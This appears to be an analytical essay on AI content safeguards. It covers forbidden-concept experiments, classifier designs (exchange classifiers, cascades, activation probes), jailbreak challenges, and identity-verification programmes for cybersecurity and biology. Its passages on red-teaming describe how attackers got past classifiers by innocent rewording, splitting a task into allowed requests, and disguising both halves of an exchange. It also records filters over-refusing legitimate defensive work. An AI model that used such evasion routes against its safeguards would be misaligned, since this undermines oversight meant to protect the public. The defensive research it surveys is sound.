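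*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, with and without a ban on that answer. When the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, the model broke the ban in 5% of its answers. When that probability was at least 80%, the ban reduced the word's use, but the model still gave it in 44% of answers. On about one prompt in six, the ban raised the forbidden word's probability.

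### Forbidden concepts inside the model

A model may leave a word out of its answer while the idea remains active in its internal calculations. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, May 2026) tested this with 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. The study used 136 base prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment, each in five versions. One version did not mention the concept, one asked for it, one banned it by name, one banned it by a description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and one banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

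They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a concept is present. A score near 1 means the concept is easy to detect. The scores below are from tests that banned a concept by describing it without naming it, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting the forbidden word in the prompt.

| Model | Concept absent | Concept banned | Concept requested |
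|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In all three models, the banned concept was harder to recover than a requested one but far easier than an absent one. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that this is weaker than the strongest white bear effect, in which banning a concept would make it more active than requesting it.

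These scores average over the whole prompt, so the probes were partly detecting the ban itself. When Ramnauth and Scassellati looked only at the last token in Llama, banning a concept by name made the most difference in the early layers. At layer 3, the score was 0.67 for a concept banned by name and 0.39 for an absent concept. The difference shrank in later layers, closer to the model's output.

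The evidence that the hidden concept shapes the answer is much weaker. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that no answer mentioned the concept when the prompt banned it by name, but they had excluded answers that did. That condition has 375 answers, compared with 408 for the prompts with no ban. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, close to the 10% for prompts that never mentioned it.

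The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers to prompts without a ban (a similarity of 0.284 against 0.275). Requesting the concept raised the similarity to 0.395. But banning something unrelated gave 0.299, more than banning the concept itself did, so the small increase may come from adding any ban.

### An instruction compared with an outside check

A model instructed to avoid a subject has to both process the subject and keep it out of the answer. A separate safety classifier takes on part of this work. It also has to represent the subject to recognise it, but this does no harm because its output is a score. When a mistake would be serious, Rana recommends filtering the model's output as well as instructing the model.

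*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using five related words. For 194 Italian cards, the researchers either told a model which words to avoid or used software to block those words. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 34% of the cards when they did neither.

| Model | Kept to the rules when told the forbidden words | Kept to the rules when software blocked them |
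|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% |

Blocking did better in two of the three cases. When it failed, the model had nearly always said the word it was supposed to describe. That breaks the rules of Taboo, but the word was not on the block list, and an outside check stops only what its designers thought to include.

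The block also had false positives because it removed every word fragment that shared a root with a forbidden word, including fragments of harmless words. A more precise version waited for a complete word before deciding. It avoided many of these mistakes, but compliance fell to 96.4% for Gemma and 87.1% for GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning.

Gemma's descriptions were also more useful under this version than under an instruction. When Gemma guessed the words from the descriptions, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of them, compared with 11.3% for those written under an instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model with a list of forbidden words becomes too cautious and writes vaguer clues. If that holds more widely, moving a rule out of the instructions could improve the answers that a company wants to allow. But both scores are low, and a list of forbidden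 words is much simpler than a classifier that has to judge meaning.

All these experiments used instructions, whereas developers mainly train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A trained refusal does not need a prompt that names the forbidden subject, so there may be nothing to set off a rebound. Castricato and colleagues also used training to address the problem, and it worked fairly well. Mann and colleagues caution that "do not mention X" is much simpler than the content policies and filters in real products. Most of the models were small, and GPT-4 and GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning performed much better than the rest, so the effect may be weaker still in today's frontier models.

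The better reason for an outside check is that the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, whether or not a prompt has activated it. Some researchers try to delete such knowledge after training, a method called unlearning. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that capabilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many unlearning methods only mask the knowledge. Sharma and colleagues' jailbreak tests, in which adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%, are also much more direct evidence than any study of pink elephants or white bears, because they tested attempts to get past the safeguards, while most of the instruction studies involved no adversary. But precise filters and topic-level blocks both sit outside the model, so none of this favours one over the other.

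### Is a topic easier to define than its harmful part?

The argument for breadth is that a broad rule leaves a reviewer less to decide. A reviewer enforcing "nothing about elephants" has to recognise an elephant, but one enforcing "nothing about pink elephants" also has to decide what counts as pink, including borderline cases such as a salmon-coloured elephant or a grey one at sunset. Someone who wants a pink elephant can try one shade after another until a description gets through.

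This is an inference from the saying, and none of the experiments above tested it. Anthropic makes the related argument that beneficial and harmful biology are often hard to tell apart. The company spent several weeks rewriting its biology classifier's rules to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and consulted internal and external experts. That supports the view that a narrow rule takes more work, but it does not show that "biology" is an easy category to define.

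OpenAI met a small version of the problem when its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training that rewarded metaphors with creatures. The company removed that reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool as a stopgap. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the instruction told the model not to mention six named creatures or "other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question.

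The general category covers creatures that nobody thought to list, but the exception for relevance requires the judgement that a broad rule was supposed to avoid. OpenAI needed an exception like this because a programmer may need to ask about a program named after an animal. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for odd creature words, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Rana also suggests banning a category, such as "any cities" instead of "Paris", but his reason is that a ban that never names Paris should be less likely to prime the model to produce it. He has not tested this, and he expects it to help only where naming the word caused the failure. Castricato and colleagues likewise left bans on whole topics for future work.

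Older experiments suggest that people can struggle to avoid a category even when it is easy to state. Wegner and colleagues cite two studies from the 1940s in which people had to respond to words without naming colours. They often named colours even under threat of an electric shock. This difficulty matters less for a separate classifier, which only has to recognise a topic.

Recognition isn't perfect either. To check GPT-4's judgements, two members of Castricato and colleagues' team read 200 replies and decided whether each mentioned the forbidden subject, directly or indirectly. They disagreed on nine (4.5%), although the subjects were mostly specific things such as a brand or a tourist site. Biology is much less clearly defined. Questions about sourdough, a blood test or the history of the plague might or might not count as biology, and the same is true of "What is protein?", which Understanding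 AI tried on Fable 5.

The borderline cases of "elephants" include mammoths and elephant-shaped teapots, and a reviewer who wrongly allows one of these has not let through a pink elephant. The borderline cases of "pink elephants" are elephants that are almost pink, so mistakes there are riskier. A mistake at the edge of a broad topic usually leaves a harmless user without an answer, whereas one at the edge of a narrow topic may release the content that the rule is meant to stop. The argument for breadth therefore holds even if topics have blurred edges, as long as those edges are far from the dangerous content.

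Anthropic's safety margin relies on the same idea and has the same weakness, because a disguised request may no longer look like biology. A block on biology would also not cover the engineering and purchasing involved in making a biological weapon, however carefully a company defined the topic.

A fairly simple, direct test of the argument would be to have several reviewers label the same requests twice, once under a rule against the whole topic and once under a rule against only its harmful part. The disagreement rates would show which rule is easier to apply, and the disputed requests would show whether the mistakes fall on harmless questions or dangerous ones.

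## The case for precise filters

A narrow rule takes more work to write and enforce than a block on a whole topic. But if research can make a classifier both harder to evade and less likely to block harmless requests, a company needs the broad block only until the narrow rule is ready, if at all. The best evidence that research can do this comes from two papers on precise filters that Anthropic published before it launched Fable 5 with a broad filter.

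### Teaching a classifier what to allow

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues wrote for their chemical-weapons classifier has two lists. The harmful list covers acquiring, making and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the checks on buying them. The harmless list is much longer. It includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and fireworks, gardening advice, and even other crimes such as phishing scams, because the classifier is supposed to recognise only chemical weapons.

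To turn the lists into training data, the researchers used a language model without safety training to write requests on the listed subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. They removed any refusals, then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. They also added ordinary requests and answers from contractors as further examples of what to allow. The input classifier learned to judge whole requests, and the output classifier learned to predict from the first part of an answer whether the whole answer would be harmful.

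Even this precise filter has one broad rule. It blocks any attempt to teach the model a cipher or an invented language, whatever the message, because a classifier cannot judge text it cannot read.

The harmless list also helped the classifier catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from that list, keeping only the contractors' examples. The version trained with the list was more than 40% more robust, probably because lower scores for harmless requests allow a lower threshold. In the earlier example, a student's question about vaccines scored 0.7 and a disguised request for a weapon scored 0.6, so no threshold could let the student through and stop the disguised request. If better training lowers the student's score to 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 does both.

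Sharma and colleagues got a better classifier by starting from a raw language model than from one already trained to be harmless. They suspect that the safety-trained model had learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, whereas their rules covered only explosives connected with chemical weapons. Larger classifiers, more training examples and more kinds of rewriting generally increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate.

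### From the prototype to the public challenge

Participants spent 3,000 hours attacking Sharma and colleagues' prototype and submitted 113 reports of possible jailbreaks. The attacks in nine of these got answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got fully detailed answers to more than five. The best attacks mostly reworded questions to look innocent or drew out very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader. One seemed to beat the system completely, but the cause was a software fault that kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it, which would also have happened with a broader classifier.

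Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a filter that leaks some answers can still be useful. They imagine a project of 50 steps, each of which must succeed. Someone with full instructions completes a step 95% of the time, and someone with half the detail completes it 50% of the time. Their best participant got full answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

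0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

With an unguarded model, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With the guarded model, it is 0.77⁵⁰, or about one in 470,000. Both figures hold only if the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each. A real attacker can repeat a failed step or ask another question about it, so the true reduction may be far smaller.

For the next version, which refused about 1.74% of traffic, the researchers expanded the harmless list, added more kinds of rewriting and reset the thresholds. They then trained classifiers with the narrower chemical-weapons rules. According to Anthropic's post on the paper, these classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was too small a change to distinguish from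 chance.

An output classifier can also stop an answer too late, after the dangerous part has appeared. Sharma and colleagues examined the answers that the classifier had cut short and found that it had acted too late in 1.17% of the jailbreak attempts. They also prompted a larger, general-purpose model to act as the classifier, without special training. It caught fewer attacks, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run, which suggests that the training on written rules accounts for much of the improvement.

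In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Another participant's method was borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of one answer as input.

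Nobody broke the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, in a similar number of hours, but the two tests differed in their questions, rules and participants, so the comparison cannot show that the prototype survived because it blocked more. The challenge was also easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated accounts with many flags and retrained the classifiers. Even so, the universal jailbreak shows that a precise filter with few false positives can fail against a determined group within days.

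### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing revealed a weakness in the design. The input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer, so an attacker could disguise an exchange to make each half look harmless on its own. The disguises also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, since the large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

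Their successor system, published in January 2026, developed in three steps. The first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then checks the answer alongside it as the answer appears. An answer about "food flavourings" may look innocent on its own but not next to a request that uses the phrase as a code word.

The table compares the designs. A serious vulnerability here is a single attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

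| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live queries refused | Cost of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the older design and refused about half as many live queries. One person found a universal jailbreak for it after 100 hours, while people found four in the older design after an average of 27 hours each. But the exchange classifier needed more compute, because a fairly large classifier now had to read every answer.

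### A first stage that can over-flag

The second step reduced compute with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier needed about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

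Many false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it never blocks anyone. In the final system, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, while the system as a whole refused 0.05%. More than 99% of the exchanges that the first stage flagged therefore went through without users noticing. If the first stage had blocked everything it flagged, the system would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

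A topic check can serve as the first stage of a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 used a fast classifier to detect conversations about biology and a more compute-intensive one to examine those it flagged. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising its harmful part, as the pink elephant argument suggests. A precise filter can take advantage of this by using a broad rule to select exchanges for closer examination, then blocking only those that the narrow rule covers.

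A narrow rule in a cascade is still less safe than a broad one. The second stage can misclassify a disguised request, and it never checks an exchange that the first stage misses. Expert testers outside Anthropic's reward scheme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the scheme had found none, so the scheme's results probably underestimate what the most skilled attackers can do.

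### Probes on the model's internal activity

In the third step, the first stage became a probe, the same kind of simple classifier that Ramnauth and Scassellati used to look for forbidden concepts inside a model. While the main model writes, it produces a long list of numbers at each token that represent its internal activity. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into an estimate of how likely the exchange is to be harmful:

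p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of numbers, W is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

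A probe that reacts to single words would interrupt many harmless answers. The researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that it would flag text only when the signs of harm were consistent. They also penalised confident false alarms most heavily during training, because one is enough to stop an answer.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. That would be a problem if it blocked them, but it matters much less when the probe is only a first stage.

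The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. When the probe flags an exchange, the classifier examines it too, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. A disguised request that fools one may still be caught because the other gives it a high score. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's text more easily than its internal activity.

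Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of that traffic. In about 1,700 hours of testing, participants found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The system needed about one-fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

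Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the paper gives the older design's rate on live traffic as 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by 73% in the same comparison, but that figure is based on very few discoveries. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, luck alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems tested also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and half the questions over the course of testing.

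So the size of the improvement in robustness is uncertain. But the case for precise filters holds as long as they reduce false positives without reducing robustness, and these results show no evidence of a loss. Fewer false positives also make each remaining flag better evidence of misuse, which should help the company notice someone who keeps attacking the system.

### Finer distinctions in cybersecurity

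Both papers dealt with weapons. With Fable 5, Anthropic could apply the same methods to subjects where harmful and legitimate work overlap much more. In July 2026 it published four categories of cybersecurity use, an attempt to write precise rules for one such subject.

Anthropic sorted tasks partly by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It prohibited techniques for hiding from security software because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm, even though defenders regularly use some of them. It classed taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, but a filter that blocked all of cybersecurity would block it too.

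The rule against finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find was harder to apply. It targets uplift directly, since an attacker gains little from help that is available elsewhere. But a classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it, and the right answer changes whenever another company releases a better model.

Anthropic used a simpler rule for Fable 5.1. The model can search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which users receive it. Anthropic chose this rule because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. The rule measures danger less directly, but a classifier can usually detect which kind of code the user has supplied.

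The new cybersecurity safeguards described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 use the same arrangement as the January system. A probe picks out traffic related to cybersecurity, and a separate classifier then helps determine what to block. The card reports that in a test on recorded sessions of defensive programming, these safeguards blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5's did. In another test, they caught essentially all the examples of harmful use.

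A fixed set of examples cannot show how the safeguards hold up against someone who adapts, so Anthropic also built an automated attacker, a language model without safeguards that stands in for a human tester. It could call the guarded model up to 400 times, see when a request was blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Its tasks included ransomware and data theft, and software checked whether each attack had worked. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

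This is the most direct evidence from a commercial product that false positives can fall without a loss of robustness. But it comes from the company's own test, and it does not show that a safety margin is unnecessary. Anthropic kept a wide margin on Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and its safeguards still block more defensive programming than those on Claude Opus 5.

An outside test also showed a limit of precise rules. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into smaller requests that the rules allow. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. Still, a filter that examines one request at a time may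 miss a plan spread over many, and allowing more harmless work makes more of the steps in such a plan available.

Progress was also uneven. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the June withdrawal flagged more harmless programming than the one it replaced. Two months later, Fable 5.1 launched with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This sequence fits the view that breadth is a stopgap, with the company blocking too much in an emergency and then narrowing the block as the classifier improves.

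### The August 2026 biology update

Biology was a harder case because Fable 5 had launched with almost the whole subject blocked. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a biology classifier trained on the rewritten rules described earlier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

Fable could now help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and it could help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. Dual-use requests still went to Opus 5.

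If the new classifier still catches everything it is meant to catch, the 85% figure means that most biology fallbacks before the update were on content Anthropic blocked only as a safety margin. Several weeks of work would then have removed most of that margin, which would strongly support the view that broad blocks are temporary.

The assumption is difficult to check, because a classifier also triggers less often when it misses more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research. The company gives no recall figure, no results from people trying to get past the classifier, and no comparison with the version it replaced. Its August risk report covers models and safeguards only up to July 15. Fable 5.1 launched in September with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, but the robustness tests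 in its system card are about cybersecurity.

No published test therefore appears to show that the biology safeguards were as hard to evade after the update as before, though no published evidence suggests they became weaker. Anthropic could settle the question by having the same attackers test both versions, much as it did when comparing the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### A narrower target than dual-use biology

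The lowest refusal rates come from classifiers with a much narrower target than Fable's. The 0.38-point increase in the first paper came from a classifier that targeted only chemical weapons. The 0.05% rate in the second came from one that targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. Fable's biology classifier is also supposed to stop dual-use research, which is everyday work for many scientists.

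This makes a rate of 0.05% a poor guide to what Fable could achieve. Suppose 1% of all requests involve dual-use biology. A perfect classifier meant to block dual-use biology would refuse that 1%, twenty times the rate in the paper, without making a mistake by the company's definition. Better research cannot lower the figure unless the company also changes what it wants to block.

Classifiers are also likely to make more mistakes when harmless and forbidden content are similar. Sharma and colleagues' classifier wrongly blocked far more graduate-level chemistry questions than ordinary exam questions. Their training method also seems to work best when the two kinds of content are clearly separated. They left one set of automatically generated attacks out of the training data for the later classifiers because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden material and confused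 the training. They advise others to keep harmless examples away from the boundary, but in dual-use biology, many of the requests that a company most wants to classify correctly are at the boundary.

Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at the same level of robustness and found that the larger ones generally made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry questions. They conclude that the high error rate mostly reflects the limited ability of small classifiers and should fall as models improve. But they held robustness at only 20%, so it is unclear whether larger classifiers would also make fewer mistakes at the level of robustness a company needs for dangerous biology.

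The August update is a better answer, because it applied the method to the wider target and still removed most of the fallbacks. Together with the cybersecurity results, it is good evidence that Anthropic's launch classifiers did not need to stay so broad for long. For biology, it remains unproven that the narrower classifier is as hard to evade as the broader one.

More precise filters can avoid blocking patients and students whose requests fall within the safety margin, but even a perfect text classifier would still block some legitimate users. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can send the same request, word for word, and a classifier that sees only the request has to treat them alike. To help the researcher, a company has to either allow the request from everyone and accept the risk, or find out who is asking.

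## The case for deciding by who is asking

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Evžen Wybitul proposes verifying users to decide how to handle requests that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. His example is the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" Both a vaccine developer and someone trying to make a virus harder for the body to fight might ask it.

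The rest of the conversation may contain clues to the user's purpose, but the user wrote that too, and a malicious user can easily invent a job or a research project. An identity check, a university's confirmation of employment or a government certificate is harder to fake because it comes from outside the conversation.

### How the proposed scheme works

Under Wybitul's scheme, the system refuses questions of this kind by default, and users can unlock them through verification. The company first works with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk. They break a broad subject, such as work with a dangerous pathogen, into smaller pieces and judge how often each piece serves harmless and harmful ends. The company then chooses a check for each category. Wybitul gives these examples from biology:

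| Risk | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity document |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

A classifier checks whether the model's answer contains anything from a restricted category. If it does, the system gives the answer only to users with the right credential and refuses others, naming the check they would need to complete. When the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model finish but log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

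The scheme still needs a classifier, and a well-disguised question could get past it. But the classifier only has to recognise a question's topic, not its purpose. The scheme also makes it harder to split a forbidden task into ordinary questions, because many of those questions require a credential. Wybitul has not tested the scheme, which he calls a high-level proposal.

He argues that verification cannot make legitimate users worse off if a company asks for it only where it would otherwise refuse. These users can accept the refusal, as they do now, or verify and get an answer. Safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries.

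Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely would burden users more. To estimate an upper limit on that burden, Wybitul considers a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, and calculates that it would affect 0.85% of queries. Because this figure is an average over all traffic, it doesn't show how much of the burden would fall on biologists, though each might have to verify only once.

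### Verification programmes in operation

In April 2026, Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. The Hacker News reported that Claude Mythos 5 launched under similar restrictions. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams lighter safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models.

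On October 6, Anthropic combined Glasswing and the verification programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that defenders need the most capable tools, which the public safeguards keep from them. The new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), describes them as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
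|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Organisations whose teams test systems by attacking them | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids |
| What Anthropic asks for | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Also evidence of expertise or past work, background checks on staff and stricter account security | Also proof of authority to test such systems, with a joint review by the US government |
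| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Penetration testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

Every tier still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block some work that a tier allows. The page does not list the number of members.

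Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Selective access therefore let defenders do a lot of work with a model that Anthropic would not release to the public. The figure does not show how many of those flaws they would have found with weaker models.

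Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place. For biology, Anthropic developed a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. According to Anthropic, the program gives life science professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards stay on. In September the company said it had enrolled the first participants and planned to admit more life science professionals. It did not say how many had enrolled.

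OpenAI has similar programmes. Its Trusted Access for Cyber is open to individuals. Liu enrolled in it and says in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is similar. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI selects them partly on their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

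### A blunt filter for the public and a lighter one for verified users

Verification makes a broad block on the public easier to defend. Suppose a company blocks any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. If one in 100,000 members of the public who ask about a viral protein means harm, the company blocks the question. If only one in 10 million verified virologists who ask the same question means harm, the company answers them. With these invented numbers, verification changes the company's decision only if harmful intent is at least ten times rarer among verified users than among the public.

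Verification also changes who remains subject to the public filter. Suppose 10,000 legitimate users and ten malicious ones regularly ask questions in a blocked category. If 9,000 of the legitimate users verify, the malicious share of the remaining group rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. Each flag is then better evidence of misuse, and the company has less reason to loosen the filter. The 1,000 legitimate users who cannot or will not verify are still blocked, with fewer others to join them in complaining.

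Developers who verify users still need more precise filters, since a student should not have to prove their identity to ask about proteins. Anthropic has used both approaches. When it narrowed its biology filter in August, it promised researchers a separate route to the dual-use work that the filter still blocks.

Some of the people who have to go through verification support it. Van de Meer is an independent security researcher who reports flaws to the owners of the affected systems. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes how a safeguard interrupted his work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although he had not planned anything offensive. He applied to the programme the same day, and wrote that he would have been more worried if the restriction did not exist.

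### Delays, identity documents and stored data

An engineer had the opposite reaction in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude Code had found a security flaw in a product he was responsible for before a safeguard stopped the work. To continue with Claude, he would have had to hand over an identity document and wait several business days, and Anthropic might still have turned him down. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, to demonstrate the flaw, help fix it and confirm that the fix worked.

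Delay matters in security because attackers may already be using a flaw while defenders wait for approval. Anthropic now aims to review applications for the lowest tier within two days, and applicants for a higher tier get any lower tier they qualify for while they wait. Anyone can still use the public models to review code and patch known problems. A team could apply before it needs access, but an engineer who rarely does security work may only discover the programme when a request is blocked. AppSec Santa (2026) describes this happening when Claude Code refused to help analyse a malicious installation script from a worm that targeted Claude Code.

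Applicants also have to trust the company with their identity. An individual needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Blockport reports that Anthropic uses a company called Persona for identity checks and says it will not train models on the data, but the data could still leak. Wybitul warns that linking real names to requests could enable surveillance, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging that protects users' privacy.

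The engineer objects that nobody has to apply with government identification to buy a knife. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) instead draws a comparison with banks, which verify every customer and monitor transactions while payment systems still handle huge volumes. The right comparison depends on what the check gives access to. Testing your own product against a published exploit seems closer to buying a knife, while the abilities in the highest tier can affect millions of people.

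Anthropic also requires programme members to let it store their data so it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists as accepting closer monitoring in exchange for using the models without their filters, though some filters remain. Storage can be a serious problem for a company whose code is confidential or whose contracts forbid it.

This objection is somewhat weaker than it was. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose agreements barred Anthropic from keeping their data. Since October, organisations with such an exemption for Fable or Mythos models have been able to keep that exemption while using the programme internally. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, where by default the customer's own staff do any human review. The system is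 for enterprises, so it offers little to freelancers. People without an exemption also cannot avoid storage by staying with the public model, because the 30-day rule applies to Fable 5 as well.

### People without an institution

Independent researchers can join Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. Van de Meer offered an identity document, a description of what he wanted to do, and his blog and public profiles as evidence of his work. But individuals can apply only for Defense Access. However good their record, they can get help confirming a flaw but not with the exploit development that Anthropic reserves for organisations.

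Small firms face a similar barrier. A penetration testing firm without a recognised accreditation or listing can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document recent work. A new firm would have to wait, and even an approved firm needs separate permission to use the models for clients. These rules make it harder to gain access through a fake company, but they favour established firms.

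Small businesses could also get help with their security without direct access. Anthropic accepts applications from companies that want to build defensive security products on its models, provided that customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. The company that builds the product takes on the verification.

For biology, Feldman and colleagues propose that universities, hospitals and companies vouch for their own researchers, whom they already check when hiring and when reviewing experiments. An institution could also sponsor an independent researcher. If that person misused the model, the institution might lose its own access, which gives it a reason to check carefully but also to refuse anyone unusual. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal as a sign of risk, so an outsider with unfashionable ideas could look dangerous simply because nobody wanted to sponsor them.

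They reply that people outside research institutions have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic virus, and that most designs are useless without a laboratory. However, they are writing about specialised tools for work such as protein design, which they contrast with general-purpose language models that many people have legitimate reasons to use. Their reply is therefore much weaker for a model like Fable, because a student might want help understanding a virology paper without intending to enter a laboratory.
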